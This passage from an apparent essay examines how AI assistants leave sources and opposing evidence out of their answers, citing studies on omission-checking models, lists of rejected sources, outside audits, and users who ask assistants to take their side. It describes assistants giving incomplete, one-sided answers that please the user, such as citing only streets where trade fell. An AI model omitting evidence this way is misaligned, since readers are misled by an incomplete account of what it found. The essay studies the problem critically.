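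A second assistant could supply the missing knowledge, but it needs the right task. Fox and colleagues asked language models to check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling sound notes from those with added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact had been removed (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Rewording the prompt or taking votes did not produce a usable checker.

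The checker performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even with a transcript, the most sensitive version caught only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the complete ones. An answer about cycle lanes has no transcript, so a second assistant would have to run its own search and might miss the same sources as the first.

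Finished answers don't show which sources were available, but this is a design decision that companies could change. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no text to inspect. An assistant could provide some by listing the sources it found and rejected, with a few words on each. In Hagar's audit, such a list would have had about seven entries for the GPT models and three for the Claude models, which is short enough to read.

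A list of rejected sources can include only what the search found. In Xiao and Yu's results, Qwen3-Next found opposing evidence but often didn't open it, which such a list would have shown. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the search often didn't return the opposing evidence, so the list would have omitted it too. Seeing a list of rejected sources, the officer might then trust the answer more than she should. If the assistant also showed its search queries, she would have a chance to spot a slanted one.

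*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a medical system that lists only the important sentences missing from an AI summary of a patient's notes. It learns from old summaries which sentences clinicians tend to include, so their past practice sets the standard for what a reader should see. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted. The same approach might work for a planning department, which has years of officers' reports summarising objections. It would be harder to apply to political news, where people disagree about what a good summary contains.

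*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at detecting deleted text, but did substantially better when placeholders marked where text had been removed. A brief note such as "two studies with the opposite result left out for length" might help readers in the same way, though the test involved only models.

Outside auditors can look for omissions that no individual user would notice by running the same question many times and recording everything the model received. They can't correct the officer's answer this morning, but they can tell her which kinds of source an assistant tends to drop, and their findings can put pressure on the company. Commercial products rarely give researchers the access that Hagar had, so the version they audit may behave differently from the company's own assistant.

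The argument is therefore weaker than it seems. Users can correct the kinds of omission they expect and learn about recurring ones from random slots or audits. But if nobody expected an omission and the search never found the source, users have almost no way to discover it with the controls that assistants now offer.

### When users ask for agreement

Even a user who can see what an assistant left out may be happy to leave it out. The shopkeeper could tell his assistant never to cite cycling groups, or to stop arguing with him. Better controls will help such users get a more one-sided selection, as the sliders seem to have done for some news readers.

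Designers could include a range of views by default, since few people change optional settings. Users who ask for agreement may also be poorly informed, because they ask before seeing what the assistant will leave out. Leung and Urminsky found that broader answers need not be less appealing.

One reason to respect the request is that somebody has to decide which views count as a fair range. On abortion or immigration, that decision is political, and a company that makes it for all its users has a great deal of influence. Adults may also choose a partisan newspaper without justifying it, and it isn't obvious why an assistant should be stricter than a newsagent. Finally, a user who feels lectured can switch to a more agreeable product, and the designer's careful default will then do no good.

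Xie and Qi try to avoid the conflict by having their assistant describe the feed and leave the decision to the user. They argue that "Your feed is 70% food" respects the user's autonomy and "You should diversify" does not. This seems a sensible starting point, although they didn't test the more insistent version, so they can't show that users would have liked it less. The approach works better for food than for politics, because describing a feed as "80% left-wing" depends on a disputed judgement about each article.

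The right response also depends on what the user is asking for. If the shopkeeper is writing a speech against the lane and wants only arguments against it, a one-sided answer is appropriate. If he wants sympathy, the assistant can be kind without leaving out any evidence, and Rathje and colleagues found that validation without one-sided facts did little to harden opinions. A factual question, such as whether the lane will reduce his takings, is more difficult if he has already told the assistant to always take his side. If the assistant then cites only the streets where trade fell, he may borrow money or close the shop because of an answer that his own instruction largely determined.

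For questions like that, an assistant should probably include the strongest opposing evidence unless the user explicitly asks for one side, and say when it has left the other side out. The shopkeeper can still get a partisan answer, but he will be told that it is one. The officer's work inbox needs a stricter rule. Her job requires her to read objections, so her employer can reasonably prevent her assistant from hiding them, even if she would prefer not to see them.
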